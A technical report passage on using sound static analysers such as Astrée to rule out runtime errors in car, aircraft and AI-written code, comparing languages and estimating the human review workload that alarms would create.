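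A developer who has changed one module only has to wait for that module's analysis. In the C system, this cuts the typical wait from 12 minutes to 4 seconds, but in braking only from 41 seconds to 20. Analyzing the modules in parallel also saves time, but a pass still takes at least as long as its slowest module. With enough machines, one pass over the braking modules would take about 32 seconds, slightly less than integration analysis, but one pass over cruise control would still take 789 seconds. Inferring contracts added about 10% to the running time for braking. The paper does not give the number of rounds the inference needed.

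Headers and nested loops add the same analysis overhead whoever writes them, so agent-written C++ would probably have it too, although Bosch did not test any. The overhead would be worst for code split into many small C++ modules.

### Two large code bases

The comparison favours module-level analysis when the system is large. One Bosch team analysed control software with about two million lines of code in 3,000 C files. Integration analysis ran for more than three days, even at low precision. The team also tried high precision, with unrolled loops and relations between variables, but gave up after several weeks. Analysing the modules separately took 12 hours, and more machines could have shortened that. The module-level framework also made high precision practical, although it is unclear from the paper whether the 12 hours include it.

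Inferred contracts cut the module-level alarms in this system by 28%, a much smaller reduction than in braking. The modules still raised more alarms than the integrated system, mainly because the analysis covered all their code and not only the part in use. Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues give no absolute numbers here, so it's impossible to tell whether the reviewers had hundreds of alarms left or tens of thousands.

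The second team maintained a library that several car systems use, with about one million lines in 2,000 C files. Each module has 10 to 50 source files and a few thousand lines. At high precision, Astrée reached over 90% of the code in most modules and raised between 10 and 100 alarms in each. If the modules cover all 2,000 files, there are 40 to 200 modules and 400 to 20,000 alarms in total.

These alarms were easy to review because the chain of function calls leading to each one was at most three calls long. In an integrated system, the chain is often long and hard to follow. About 10% of the alarms required a code change, which the Bosch team describes as remarkably high for abstract interpretation in industry. For a single module, that means 1 to 10 changes and 9 to 90 alarms that someone has to review but that require no change.

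### Justified alarms

The 10% is not a rate of bugs in the product, because it includes justified alarms, like the one on the library function that returns entry `i` of a ten-element array without checking `i`. The developers can add a test to that function, or they can write the limit down as a contract:

```c
/// [[ requires: i >= 0 && i < 10 ]]
int get_entry(int i);
```

The alarm then disappears from the library, and a new one appears only at a caller that might pass some other number. Many teams instead mark such an alarm as harmless in a comment. Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues consider contracts safer, because a comment gives no warning when a new caller passes 12. Contracts also help when one team writes the code and another verifies it, perhaps in a different time zone. The verification engineers can write the contract themselves, and then they don't have to trace other alarms to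 the same cause.

The paper does not divide the 10% into justified alarms and errors that a current product could trigger. Few of the changes might matter to a team that only wants to ship one car, while a team that reuses its modules would value most of them. Agent-written code could be in either situation, depending on whether other programs will call it.

### Late analysis on aircraft software

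Late analysis has worked best on aircraft control software. In 2003, Blanchet and colleagues analysed a program with 132,000 lines of C and about 10,000 global variables. The analyser they started from raised 1,200 false alarms. They repeatedly traced a sample of the alarms to their causes, improved the analyser and reran it until 11 alarms remained, or 3 in some versions of the program. A full run took 1 hour and 40 minutes, which fell to 40 minutes when they dropped the octagons that had not improved the result of an earlier run. Only 400 of the program's 2,600 groups of variables needed an octagon.

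The analyser's developers deliberately chose a program that had run for ten years without a runtime error, so they could treat every alarm as a fault in the analyser. That is sensible when building an analyser, but new code has no such record. Someone has to work out whether each alarm is true before anyone adjusts the analyser to remove it.

Engineers at Airbus then used Astrée without its developers' head start. *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, by Souyris and Delmas, describes a control program of about 200,000 preprocessed lines. Each run took about six hours. The first gave 467 alarms, and adjusting the settings for loops and widening reduced that to 327.

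Many of the rest came from one widely used interpolation function, which divides by the difference between neighbouring table elements, as in the code that Bosch's contracts could not describe. Suppose the table is {0, 10, 25, 45}. Interval analysis places the lower neighbour in [0, 25] and the upper one in [10, 45], so their difference lies in [−15, 45], which contains zero and triggers an alarm. The Airbus engineers inserted a directive that makes Astrée analyse each position in the table separately. The differences are then 10, 15 and 20, and the alarm disappears. In the real program, the directive also removed many alarms in code that used the function's result, and the total fell from 327 to 11.

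The technique worked because the tables were constants that Astrée could read. Module-level analysis could use the same technique if the table belonged to the module. If the table were passed in as an argument from another module, Astrée could rely only on the properties specified in the contract.

Each run took six hours, so the engineers could not experiment on the full program. They copied the code around an alarm into a small program, gave its inputs the ranges that Astrée had computed for the full program, and looked for a remedy there. Even late analysis therefore relied on small pieces of code for much of the work, and the method is close to what Bosch's harness does with inferred contracts. Souyris and Delmas warn that an alarm in the full program can occasionally be missing from the small one.

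They eventually removed every false alarm. At least one of the last 11 alarms was a real error. The program stored a constant too large for a signed integer, and the C standard lets the compiler decide the result. Most compilers do what the programmer intended, so this error was unlikely to cause harm.

The specialist work behind these results was considerable. Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues, in *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation*, report that building Astrée and adapting it to the first family of aircraft programs took three years, from 2001 to 2003. A second family took from 2003 to 2004, since much of the earlier work carried over. Programs in these families have between 100,000 and a million lines, and the analysis takes between 2 and 53 hours and ends with no false alarms. Space software needed further additions. Astrée's developers had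 to teach it about quaternions, which describe rotations with four numbers, before it could prove a 14,000-line docking safety program in under an hour. (They analysed a C version generated from a model. The version in operation was in Ada.)

Three years of work was worthwhile because the engineers could reuse it on each new program from the same generator, adjusting at most some settings. A company might get part of this benefit for agent-written code by requiring its agents to follow strict templates, but none of these studies tried that.

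### Late analysis on car software

Late analysis looks worse on car software. Kastner (2017) reports two projects without the years of specialisation. One, a brake control unit with 177,608 preprocessed lines, is nearly as large as the Airbus program. Astrée took 56 minutes and found 776 places where a runtime error might occur. It reached 78% of the code because the set-up treated some inputs as constant, and the remaining code depends on them. If those inputs vary in the car, the product runs code that the analysis did not cover.

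The second project was a tank control unit with 2.85 million preprocessed lines. Astrée took 17 hours and reported 1,657 places with possible errors. Preprocessing copies header files into each source file, so these line counts are not comparable with Bosch's.

The engineers then replaced two large standard components with stubs that allow for everything the components might do. The running time fell to 5 hours and 14 minutes, and the findings for the rest of the software hardly changed. A further run, which took account of which tasks can interrupt which others, removed about four fifths of the reported data races but brought the running time back up to more than 16 hours. Kastner's figures do not include a review of all the possible runtime errors, so the effort needed to reach zero alarms on either unit is unknown.

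Late analysis has become easier to set up since then. *Automatic Sound Static Analysis for Integration Verification of AUTOSAR Software* (Kaestner, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers often had to split or simplify a project before Astrée could handle it, and work out by hand which tasks to analyse and with what priorities. Newer versions read this information from the project's description files. *Analyze This! Sound Static Analysis for Integration Verification of Large-Scale Automotive Software* (Kaestner, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019), co-written by Schlund, who also co-wrote the Bosch study, had already reported quick and precise results on large integrated car programs. Bosch's three-day run may therefore be harder than a typical case.

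Some errors also appear only after integration. *Establishing Sound Static Analysis for Integration Verification of Large-Scale Software* (Schmidt, 2019) describes introducing sound analysis for several million lines of car software, especially to find errors that integration causes. In the brake control unit, Astrée found four data races between two tasks, all of them real. Bosch's driver calls one function at a time, so it would not reveal such races. A project that needs to rule out these errors must run late analysis anyway, so early analysis is additional work.

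### Human effort

Machine time costs much less than engineers' time, but there is little evidence on how much of the engineers' time is needed. Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues report that teams got their first results within a few days with the framework, whereas learning to use Astrée properly could take up to a month. They don't report how many hours went into reviewing alarms or writing the 13 cruise control contracts. Souyris and Delmas don't give hours either, though they note that the engineer who cleared the false alarms was not an expert in the tool.

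The Bosch paper claims that early analysis is the most efficient way to handle alarms, citing *Application of Abstract Interpretation to the Automotive Electronic Control System* (Yamaguchi, Brain and colleagues, 2019), a Toyota study about a tool that maps how parts of a program depend on one another. The Toyota study reports that the most expensive rework occurs when engineers have to return to system design after a system test. It also estimates that a designer needs up to 15 minutes to work out by hand where one pointer leads, or about 125 hours for the 500 pointers in a control unit. Neither finding shows how long an alarm takes to resolve early or late. Measuring that would require timing developers on the same alarms just after they wrote the code and again months later.

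The call chains in Bosch's library are short because modules are analysed separately. This does not require anyone to remember the code, so the advantage should also hold for code written by agents.

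## What runtime errors does AI-written code contain, and in which languages can they be ruled out?

The alarm counts from Bosch and Airbus concern code written by people or by generators that people designed. Nobody seems to have published a count of sound-analyser alarms per thousand lines for code from coding agents. Researchers have instead counted crashes in tests, warnings from bug finders and changes that developers later undid. These counts show which errors AI-written code tends to contain, but they are only weak evidence of how many alarms a sound analyser would raise. Agents also mostly write Python and JavaScript, while most industrial sound analysers are for C and C++.

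### Errors in generated programs

*Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) contains the largest collection of errors, taken from seven models' solutions to 1,651 programming-contest problems in C, C++, Java and Rust. The collection includes only the 86,726 programs that did not compile (52,669) or hit a runtime error in a test (34,057). A language model sorted the errors by cause. On a sample of runtime errors, its labels matched human labels in 81% to 91% of cases, depending on the programming language.

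The table shows the main runtime errors when the models received a plain prompt.

| Runtime error | C | C++ | Java | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds access | 51% | 60% | 46% | 28% |
| Numeric overflow | 5% | 4% | 5% | 44% |
| Out of memory | 32% | 11% | 2% | 1% |
| Endless recursion | 1% | 8% | 14% | 3% |
| Division by zero | 3% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Null pointer | 2% | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Wrong assumption about the input format | 1% | 4% | 26% | 22% |
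| Number of errors | 2,955 | 1,616 | 4,051 | 5,700 |

Out-of-bounds accesses, overflows, divisions by zero, null pointers and other undefined behaviour make up 64% of the runtime errors in C and 74% in C++. Analysers such as Astrée check for all of these. The out-of-bounds share may be somewhat too high, because the classifier tended to assign that label when a program crashed without a clear message.

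A Rust debug build checks every arithmetic operation and stops at an overflow, while a C, C++ or Java program normally carries on with a wrong number. The 44% for Rust therefore does not mean that the models are worse at arithmetic in Rust. The tests probably missed many overflows in the C programs that a sound analyser would have reported. Not every overflow in Rust would be an error in C, though, because subtracting 1 from an unsigned 0 stops a Rust debug build and has a defined result in C.

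When a program failed its tests, the model received the result and had up to two more attempts. Depending on the kind of runtime error, roughly 60% to 75% of the programs still crashed or no longer compiled, and at most about 10% passed every test. The others ran but gave wrong output, and a sound analyser could accept such programs.

Because the collection contains only failures, it shows the mix of errors but not how often they occur. Contest programs are short and self-contained, and the models, unlike coding agents, could not run a compiler or debugger while writing. The newest of the seven models, GPT-oss:120b (August 2025), produced 132 runtime errors in Java, against 924 for the older and smaller Qwen2.5 14B. Out-of-bounds accesses made up similar shares of these errors, 42% and 50% respectively. The number of errors may therefore fall quickly as models improve while the mix changes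 slowly, but two models are weak evidence for a trend.

Blain and Noiseux (2026) report in *Broken by Default* that 55.8% of 3,500 generated programs were vulnerable. They gave seven models 500 prompts chosen to be security-critical, 100 each on memory allocation, integer arithmetic, authentication, cryptography and input handling. The models range from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, and each answered every prompt once, without tools. Blain and Noiseux checked the programs with COBALT, a product of the company they founded. Many of the vulnerabilities it found, such as weak password storage, are not runtime errors.

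COBALT backed only 1,055 findings with a result from Z3, an automatic solver for logical formulas. The rest are pattern matches. The most typical finding looks like this:

```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

COBALT uses Z3 to check whether any 32-bit `n`, multiplied by the size of an integer, gives a product that wraps round to a number smaller than `n`. With four-byte integers, n = 2³⁰ + 1 does, because 4n = 2³² + 4, which wraps to 4. The program then has room for one integer and writes out of bounds when it stores a second. But the check allows any value of `n` and doesn't account for the callers, which may never pass such a value. It also assumes 32-bit sizes. On a typical 64-bit system, the product does not wrap for any positive 32-bit `n`.

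Such a finding resembles an alarm from a module-level analysis without contracts. It is justified if the function must accept any `n`, but false if the function's contract limits `n` to 1,000. Blain and Noiseux tested seven selected findings by running the programs with suitable inputs and reproduced six, including four memory errors. This confirms that the errors can occur, but not that a real product would trigger them. The 55.8% is therefore a poor estimate for agents working in ordinary repositories. The experiment does show that these models often leave out the check before an allocation. In a smaller run with 50 prompts, explicit security instructions lowered the share of flagged programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%.

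### Comparisons with human-written code

In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) compared 7,223 C++ programs from three open-weight models with 1,695 human solutions to the same contest tasks. They first ran the programs with sanitizers, which are compiler-added checks that report memory errors and undefined behaviour as a program runs. The sanitizers found errors in 9.3% of the AI-written programs that compiled and 2.6% of the human-written ones. Signed overflow was about eight times as common in the AI-written code, and writes past the end of allocated memory were about ten times as common. The human-written code had more out-of-bounds reads.

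The bounded model checker ESBMC gave the opposite ranking. Among programs for which it reached a verdict, it reported a violation in 56.9% of the AI-written ones and 60.1% of the human-written ones. One reason is that ESBMC lets the input take any value, while contest tasks limit it. In one program, ESBMC flagged `n - 1` because it overflows when `n` is the smallest possible integer, an input that no public test contains. The comparison is also incomplete because ESBMC reached a verdict for only 40% of all programs.

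The sanitizer result may not hold for agents either. Among programs that passed all their tests, the sanitizers found errors in 1.8% of the AI-written ones and 3.6% of the human-written ones. An agent usually runs the tests before it hands over its code, so the programs that passed are closer to what a project would receive. But only 19% of the AI-written programs passed all their tests, against 75% of the human-written ones, and these may come from the easier tasks. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025.

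Comparisons in real projects are less alarming but also less relevant to runtime errors. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared code marked with comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" with code from the same public repositories that predates the first such comment. CodeQL, a bug finder, raised 10.04 alerts per thousand lines of AI-written code and 13.56 for human-written code, though in C the AI-written code had the higher rate. Almost half of all alerts concerned unused or ineffective code, which rarely causes a crash.

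*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) tracked 33,596 changes that five coding agents proposed between December 2024 and July 2025, and 4,027 human changes. Within 90 days of acceptance, developers had undone 6.1% of the changes from OpenAI's Codex, 14.5% of those from the agent Devin and 11.5% of the human ones. Developers undo changes for many reasons, and they may give agents easier tasks. The study also searched the code for eight kinds of security weakness, such as hard-coded passwords, but not for divisions by zero or bad array indices. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 accepted agent changes to Python projects with the same number of matched human changes. The agents' changes led to later bugs about as often as the human changes, or less often, and most of the differences were not statistically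 significant.

Only one of these studies counts runtime errors that agents left in real repositories, and it is old. *REDO* (Li, Kan and colleagues, 2024) examined the six leading agents of August 2024 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real problems from Python projects. On average, an agent's changes caused 25.8 type errors, 11.3 uses of a missing attribute, 5.2 uses of an undefined name and 1.8 syntax errors, or about one error for every seven problems. These are typical Python failures, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent would overrun an array in C.

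*How secure is AI-generated Code* (2024) provides the nearest thing to an alarm count for AI-written C. ESBMC checked 26.6 million lines and found about four problems per file. Files averaged 86 lines, so that is roughly 46 findings per thousand lines. This rate is not comparable with the 2 to 25 alarms per thousand lines in Bosch's modules with all contracts in place. The generated files were small complete programs, many of which read unrestricted input through `scanf`, and no contracts limited that input. A useful comparison would run one sound analyser, with the same settings and harness, on agent-written and human-written modules that do the same job.

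### Why fewer errors may not mean fewer alarms

The analyser raises an alarm when it can't rule out an error, so the number of alarms depends on how easy the code is to analyse as well as on how many errors it contains. In Bosch's shared library, about one alarm in ten led to a code change. If agents made half as many of the mistakes behind those changes and everything else stayed the same, the number of alarms would fall by only about 5%. A change in coding style could easily have a larger effect on the number of alarms.

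Suppose a program keeps `count` between 1 and `SIZE` whenever `empty` is 0. Both of these lines are then correct:

```c
if (!empty) send(buf[count - 1]);

if (count >= 1 && count <= SIZE) send(buf[count - 1]);
```

An interval analysis raises a false alarm on the first line if it has not recorded how `empty` and `count` are related. The second line avoids the alarm without that relation because it has an extra test next to the access, though the test prevents no error in this program.

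C is also easier to analyse when it uses fixed-size arrays, loops with constant limits and small functions that share few variables, and harder when it calls functions through pointers. MISRA C, a coding standard for embedded software, already prohibits recursion and dynamic memory allocation, which also make analysis harder. An agent's instructions could include such rules, and the analyser could help enforce them. Ferrara, Hadarean and colleagues' report of a 2025 research seminar, *Sound Static Program Analysis in Modern Software Engineering*, suggests that an analyser could flag the places where it loses precision, so that the programmer can simplify them.

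A single line can prevent a tool from analysing a program. In the study by Mahmud and colleagues, ESBMC at first could not read 90% of the human-written programs and 23% of those written by the model Gemma. The main cause was a non-standard header. Contest programmers like it because it includes the whole standard library, but Gemma never used it. After the researchers replaced the header and made two other small edits, ESBMC could not read 22% of the human-written programs and 23% of Gemma's.

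It is unclear whether AI-written code is easier to analyse overall. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, compared 787,562 pairs of human-written and AI-written functions in Python, Java and C. The AI-written functions were about half as long and had about half the branching. Fewer branches give an analyser fewer paths to follow. But some of the missing branches may be input checks, and Nogueira and colleagues observed that generated code often omits them. Without a check, the analyser has to consider a wider range of values, which may add both true and false alarms.

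Mao and colleagues found only small structural differences between AI-written and human-written code in real repositories, but they compared samples of similar length, so they could not have detected a difference in size. The AI-written code was less repetitive, with duplicated lines making up 14% of it, compared with 28% of the human-written code. Because there is less repetition, one improvement to an analyser would probably remove fewer false alarms than it did in the generated aircraft code that Astrée analysed.

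### What each language rules out

| Language | Errors the language prevents | Errors that remain | Tools that can prove their absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and C++ | very few | invalid pointers, bad indices, overflow, division by zero, data races | Astrée, Polyspace, TrustInSoft, Eva (C), Mopsa (C), Goblint (C) |
| Python | invalid memory access, integer overflow | wrong types, missing attributes, bad indices, division by zero | Mopsa, for part of the language |
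| JavaScript | invalid memory access, most arithmetic failures | use of a missing value as an object or function | research tools such as TAJS, for part of the language |
| Rust without `unsafe` | invalid pointers, data races, uninitialised reads | bad indices, overflow, division by zero, missing values | Verus, Creusot; Kani up to fixed limits |
| SPARK | most pointer errors | the other checks, until the tool proves them | GNATprove |

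**C and C++** have the widest choice of sound tools because the need is greatest there, although C++ has fewer than C. Besides the industrial analysers, Ferrara and colleagues describe Mopsa, a research platform that also handles Python and OCaml, and Goblint, which can check multithreaded C programs for data races.

**Python** raises an exception where C might corrupt memory, although this guarantee does not cover the C libraries that many Python programs use. Python's integers grow as needed, so they do not overflow. An unhandled exception is still a runtime error, but Python programs also use exceptions deliberately, for example to detect that a dictionary lacks an entry. An analyser therefore has to determine whether the program handles each exception, not only whether one can occur.

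Most Python projects that check their code statically use a type checker such as Mypy or Pyright. These tools find many mistakes, but they are not sound. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) tested both on AI-written programs that use libraries. Pyright caught 70% of the faulty programs from Claude 3, a 2024 model, on data-science tasks, but only 20% on a broader set of tasks. After examining errors by hand, the researchers estimated that static methods could plausibly catch at most 48.5% to 77% of them, depending on the model and task set. These errors include wrong results as well as crashes.

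Whether a table has a column called `price` can depend on the file that the program reads. A type checker may not report that the column could be missing, but a sound analyser has to raise an alarm unless a contract describes the file. Python code that handles a lot of outside data would therefore need many contracts.

Type checkers also raise false alarms. When Li and colleagues ran Pyright on the original SWE-bench files, which had no runtime errors, it reported problems in 89% of cases, so they counted only problems that were new after the agent's change. This makes Pyright more useful for reviewing a change, but it doesn't prove that the code is free of runtime errors, since Pyright may miss errors in both versions.

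**JavaScript** hides many mistakes that would stop a program in another language. Ordinary division by zero gives infinity, and reading past the end of an array gives the value `undefined`. In the fragment below, suppose `i` is one too large:

```javascript
total = total + prices[i];      // total becomes NaN, "not a number"
name = items[i].name;           // stops with a type error
```

Only the second line fails. A proof of no runtime errors would therefore guarantee less in JavaScript than in C, because the same indexing mistake often produces a wrong result without a failure. TypeScript adds types to JavaScript and catches many errors of the second kind, but its designers chose convenience over soundness. Research analysers such as TAJS use abstract interpretation on JavaScript, but programs that build code or property names as they run are very hard for them to analyse.

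**Rust** prevents most memory errors at compile time. The compiler tracks which part of the program owns each piece of memory, and it rejects code that might use the memory after its release or change it from two threads at once. What remains are mainly panics, which are controlled stops:

```rust
fn mean(scores: &[u32]) -> u32 {
    let mut sum: u32 = 0;
    for &s in scores {
        sum += s;                 // may overflow
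    }
    sum / scores.len() as u32     // panics if the list is empty
}
```

The compiler accepts this function. An empty list causes a panic at the division in every build. A large enough sum causes a panic in a debug build, but by default it wraps round in the optimised build that customers get. Out-of-range array indices also cause panics, as does calling the common method `unwrap` on a missing value. A panic may be acceptable on a web server, where it might end only one request, but not in a braking controller.

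Proving that a Rust program never panics requires an additional tool. Verus and Creusot use deductive verification, so they need contracts and often loop invariants (conditions that hold on every pass through a loop). Kani is a bounded model checker. *RustMizan* (2026), a benchmark of Rust vulnerabilities, cites MIRAI, which applies abstract interpretation to the compiler's internal form of a Rust program. None of these tools has a record in industry comparable to Astrée's.

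Rust's memory guarantee also depends on code marked `unsafe`, which the compiler cannot check. Programmers need such code to call C libraries, and they usually wrap the calls in functions that other Rust code can treat as safe. If a wrapper has a mistake, Rust code that contains no `unsafe` can cause a memory error. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) reports that AI agents are good at finding such mistakes, with almost no false positives. Repeated audits found different bugs, so a single audit that finds none is weak evidence that the code has none.

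### SPARK and proof by design

**Ada** is a language for safety-critical software. Programmers can declare a number's range as part of its type, and the compiler adds checks that raise an exception on an out-of-bounds index, an overflow or a value outside its range. SPARK is a subset of Ada that leaves out features that make proof difficult and restricts pointers much as Rust does. Its tool, GNATprove, tries to prove that none of the checks can fail.

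The function `share` from the start needs no separate contract in SPARK:

```ada
function Share (Total : Natural; People : Positive) return Natural is
  (Total / People);
```

`Positive` means an integer of at least 1, so the division is safe. GNATprove must then prove at each call that the caller passes at least 1. Bosch's framework uses contracts in the same way, but in SPARK the types and contracts are part of the language, so nobody has to add a harness.

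Loops are harder. The next function adds up 1,000 scores, each between 0 and 100:

```ada
subtype Score is Integer range 0 .. 100;
type Scores is array (1 .. 1000) of Score;

function Total (S : Scores) return Integer is
   Sum : Integer := 0;
begin
   for I in S'Range loop
      Sum := Sum + S (I);
      pragma Loop_Invariant (Sum in 0 .. 100 * I);
   end loop;
   return Sum;
end Total;
```

GNATprove turns each check into a logical formula for an automatic solver. The index is safe because the loop runs only over the array's own range. For the addition, the invariant from the previous pass gives 0 ≤ Sum ≤ 100(I − 1), and the type gives 0 ≤ S(I) ≤ 100. Therefore

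0 ≤ Sum + S(I) ≤ 100 · I ≤ 100,000,

which is far below the largest 32-bit integer. The same calculation shows that the invariant still holds after this pass. In the first pass, the starting value 0 takes the place of the earlier invariant.

Without the invariant, the solver would have no useful information about `Sum` after the first pass, and the proof of the addition would fail. An interval analysis needs no invariant, but widening removes the upper bound of `Sum` and causes a false overflow alarm. Octagons do not help because they cannot express a limit of 100 times another variable. Astrée could instead unroll all 1,000 passes. SPARK avoids some false alarms, but someone has to write the annotations.

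If every proof succeeds, the SPARK code has no runtime errors of the classes that GNATprove covers. The program can still run out of memory or fail in code outside SPARK.

### Which language should an agent use?

Sound analysers are weakest for the languages that agents write most. Python and JavaScript were the most common languages in the AI-written code that Mao and colleagues collected, and Python, JavaScript and TypeScript were the most common in the changes that Kraishan studied. Both samples come from public repositories, which contain little of the embedded software that sound analysers were built for. A car maker's agents will mostly write C or C++, which existing analysers cover, because the rest of the product is written in those languages.

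A company that starts a new module could have its agents write SPARK instead. Agents don't need months to learn the language, and personal preference is not an obstacle for them. Declared ranges would also supply many of the facts that Bosch had to infer or add by hand. The main doubt is whether models write SPARK well, since they were trained on much less of it than Python or C. None of the error studies above included Ada or SPARK.

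Results for Rust partly indicate how much harder it is for models to write code in a strict language. Nogueira and colleagues recorded 23,416 programs that failed to compile in Rust and 9,953 in C++. They suggest that Rust's strict types and a shortage of training examples explain the difference. Yet models removed compilation errors more easily than runtime errors. After feedback, at most 34% of the errors of any one type remained, although many of the repaired programs still failed their tests. For an agent that can run the compiler, the main drawback of a strict language is probably the extra attempts it requires. Failed proofs may be harder to repair than compilation errors, because the message often does not show whether the code is wrong or an invariant is missing.

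SPARK and C can be mixed, but SPARK's proofs do not cover calls from C. If a C module calls `Share`, nothing in C prevents it from passing 0, so the analysis of the C module has to rule that out. SPARK is therefore most attractive for a new safety-critical module with a small interface. For changes to an existing C product, a restricted style of C seems more practical because it keeps the existing compiler, libraries and analysers. For most Python and JavaScript, type checkers and tests remain the realistic choice, though neither can prove that runtime errors are absent.

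## How much review work would the alarms create?

The review work depends on how many new lines arrive, how many alarms the analyzer raises per thousand lines, and how long a person spends on each alarm.

hours = (new lines / 1,000) × (alarms per 1,000 lines) × (minutes per alarm) / 60

Bosch's three car systems still raised about 6, 2 and 25 alarms per thousand lines with every contract in place. Suppose agents write 100,000 new lines a week, more than three times the size of those systems together. If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, people would spend about 100, 33 or 417 hours a week on alarms at those rates.

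Ten minutes is realistic for one review of an alarm, but some alarms need two. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, interviewed five developers and code reviewers at Tencent, a Chinese technology company that runs its own bug finder on every commit. They estimated that each round of review takes about ten minutes. When a developer judges an alarm to be false, a second person checks it, so a false alarm takes about 20 minutes. The second check is even more necessary for safety-critical code, because one wrongly dismissed alarm invalidates the proof.

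In Bosch's shared library, about 10% of alarms led to a code change. If those alarms take one 10-minute round and the rest take two, the average is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 19 minutes per alarm.

| Alarm rate taken from | Alarms per 1,000 lines | Alarms a week | Hours at 10 minutes | Hours at 19 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 2 | 200 | 33 | 63 |
| Driver assistance | 6 | 600 | 100 | 190 |
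| Cruise control | 25 | 2,500 | 417 | 792 |

With a 40-hour week, the work would occupy one to twenty people. These figures are an illustration, not a forecast, because the alarm rates come from human-written code and the review times are estimates from five people rather than measurements. Tencent's tool is not a sound analyser, though its most common alarms concern null pointers, array bounds and division by zero, which Astrée also reports.

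### How much code do agents add?

Companies usually publish the share of their code that AI writes. Google (2026) says AI writes 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approve all of it. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude models write more than 80% of the code that the company's engineers merge. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* gives a figure of at least 65% for Snap. Google and Anthropic both sell coding tools, so they have a reason to publicise high numbers.

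Public repositories show much lower shares. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines pull requests, the changes that developers submit for review, in 1,152 repositories for traces of AI use. In the second quarter of 2026, 16.8% of pull requests had such traces, up from 10.3% in the first quarter. These pull requests contained 22.5% of the submitted lines, so they were larger than average. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) attributes 6.7% of commits in its sample to AI in March 2026, up from 1.6% three months earlier.

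Both methods miss AI use that leaves no trace, such as code that a developer copies from a chatbot. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote about 29–30% of the Python functions from US contributors at the end of 2024. The true share in public repositories is therefore probably well above 6.7% but below the shares at Google and Anthropic.

The review workload depends less on the share of code AI writes than on the total amount of code. If AI writes 75% of the code and the total stays the same, the number of alarms changes only if AI-written code has a different alarm rate. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms before and after they adopted AI tools, and found that coding agents raised the number of lines by 30% and the number of pull requests by 23%. A November update with data up to August 2026 put the increases at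 44% and 35.7%, according to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026).

Other figures are far higher. Anthropic states in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Quartz (2026) describes a study of more than 100,000 developers in which the latest tools led to 741% more lines of code but only 20% more software releases. Chen and Stratton think their estimates are low because they average over whole firms, including engineers who don't use the tools much.

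The workload depends heavily on whether code volume grows by 44% or 741%. At the driver assistance rate and ten minutes per alarm, a team that wrote 10,000 lines a week before it had agents would spend 10 hours a week on alarms. With 44% more code, this would rise to about 14 hours, which the team could probably absorb. With eight times as much code, it would rise to 80 hours, or two people working full time. None of these volume figures is specific to embedded C, where hardware tests and safety rules may slow agents down.

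### Why the alarm rate matters most

The alarm rate varies more than the other two numbers. It differs by a factor of 12 between the braking and cruise control systems, although one company analysed both with the same tool. Growth in volume ranges from about 1.4 to 8 times, and the time per alarm from 10 to 20 minutes. There is also less evidence about the alarm rate for agent-written code than about the other two numbers.

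The team can at least partly control how much review work the alarms create. Without contracts, analyzing the braking system produced about 15 alarms per thousand lines. At that rate, 100,000 new lines a week would produce 1,533 alarms, compared with 200 with inferred contracts. At ten minutes per alarm, the contracts would save 222 hours of review a week.

The value of a handwritten contract varies much more. In cruise control, 13 contracts removed 128 alarms, so each saved about 98 minutes on average. In driver assistance, six contracts removed six alarms, so each saved ten minutes on average. If a contract takes half an hour to write, it saves time overall in cruise control but not in driver assistance, unless it also prevents the same alarm from returning in later analyses.

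Allowing ten minutes per alarm may also overstate the work, since many alarms have the same cause. In the driver-assistance code, 76 of the 102 remaining alarms came from compiler functions that Astrée did not recognize and from deliberate endless loops. A reviewer who understood one of these could probably dismiss similar ones at a glance. If those 76 took no time, the rate would fall to 1.5 alarms per thousand lines, and the weekly work would fall from 100 hours to about 25.

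But if twenty agents each handle a sensor reading differently, the reviewer has twenty causes to understand. A shared function for reading sensors would reduce them to one.

### Do reviewers have the time?

If people already inspect every line, reviewing alarms usually takes less work than the inspection. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) reports that, across five avionics projects, developers reviewed their own code at over 700 lines an hour and found 14% of the defects, while colleagues inspected it at a little over 200 lines an hour and found 68%.

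Inspecting 100,000 lines at 200 lines an hour takes 500 hours. At ten minutes each, the alarms would add between 33 and 417 hours, or 7% to 83%. At 700 lines an hour, inspection takes only 143 hours, so even the 100 hours of alarm review at the driver assistance rate would add 70%. The alarms would therefore add proportionally more work for an organisation that already reads its code quickly and less carefully.

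Many organisations struggle to keep up with code review even without a sound analyser. Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and more changes needed revision. In Woodruff's summary of the November update, the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. The economists estimate that firms spent 43.4% more labour on review and 22.7% less on writing code. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, which suggests that reviewers were still catching the additional errors. Woodruff adds that these firms all paid for engineering analytics, so they may be more disciplined than most.

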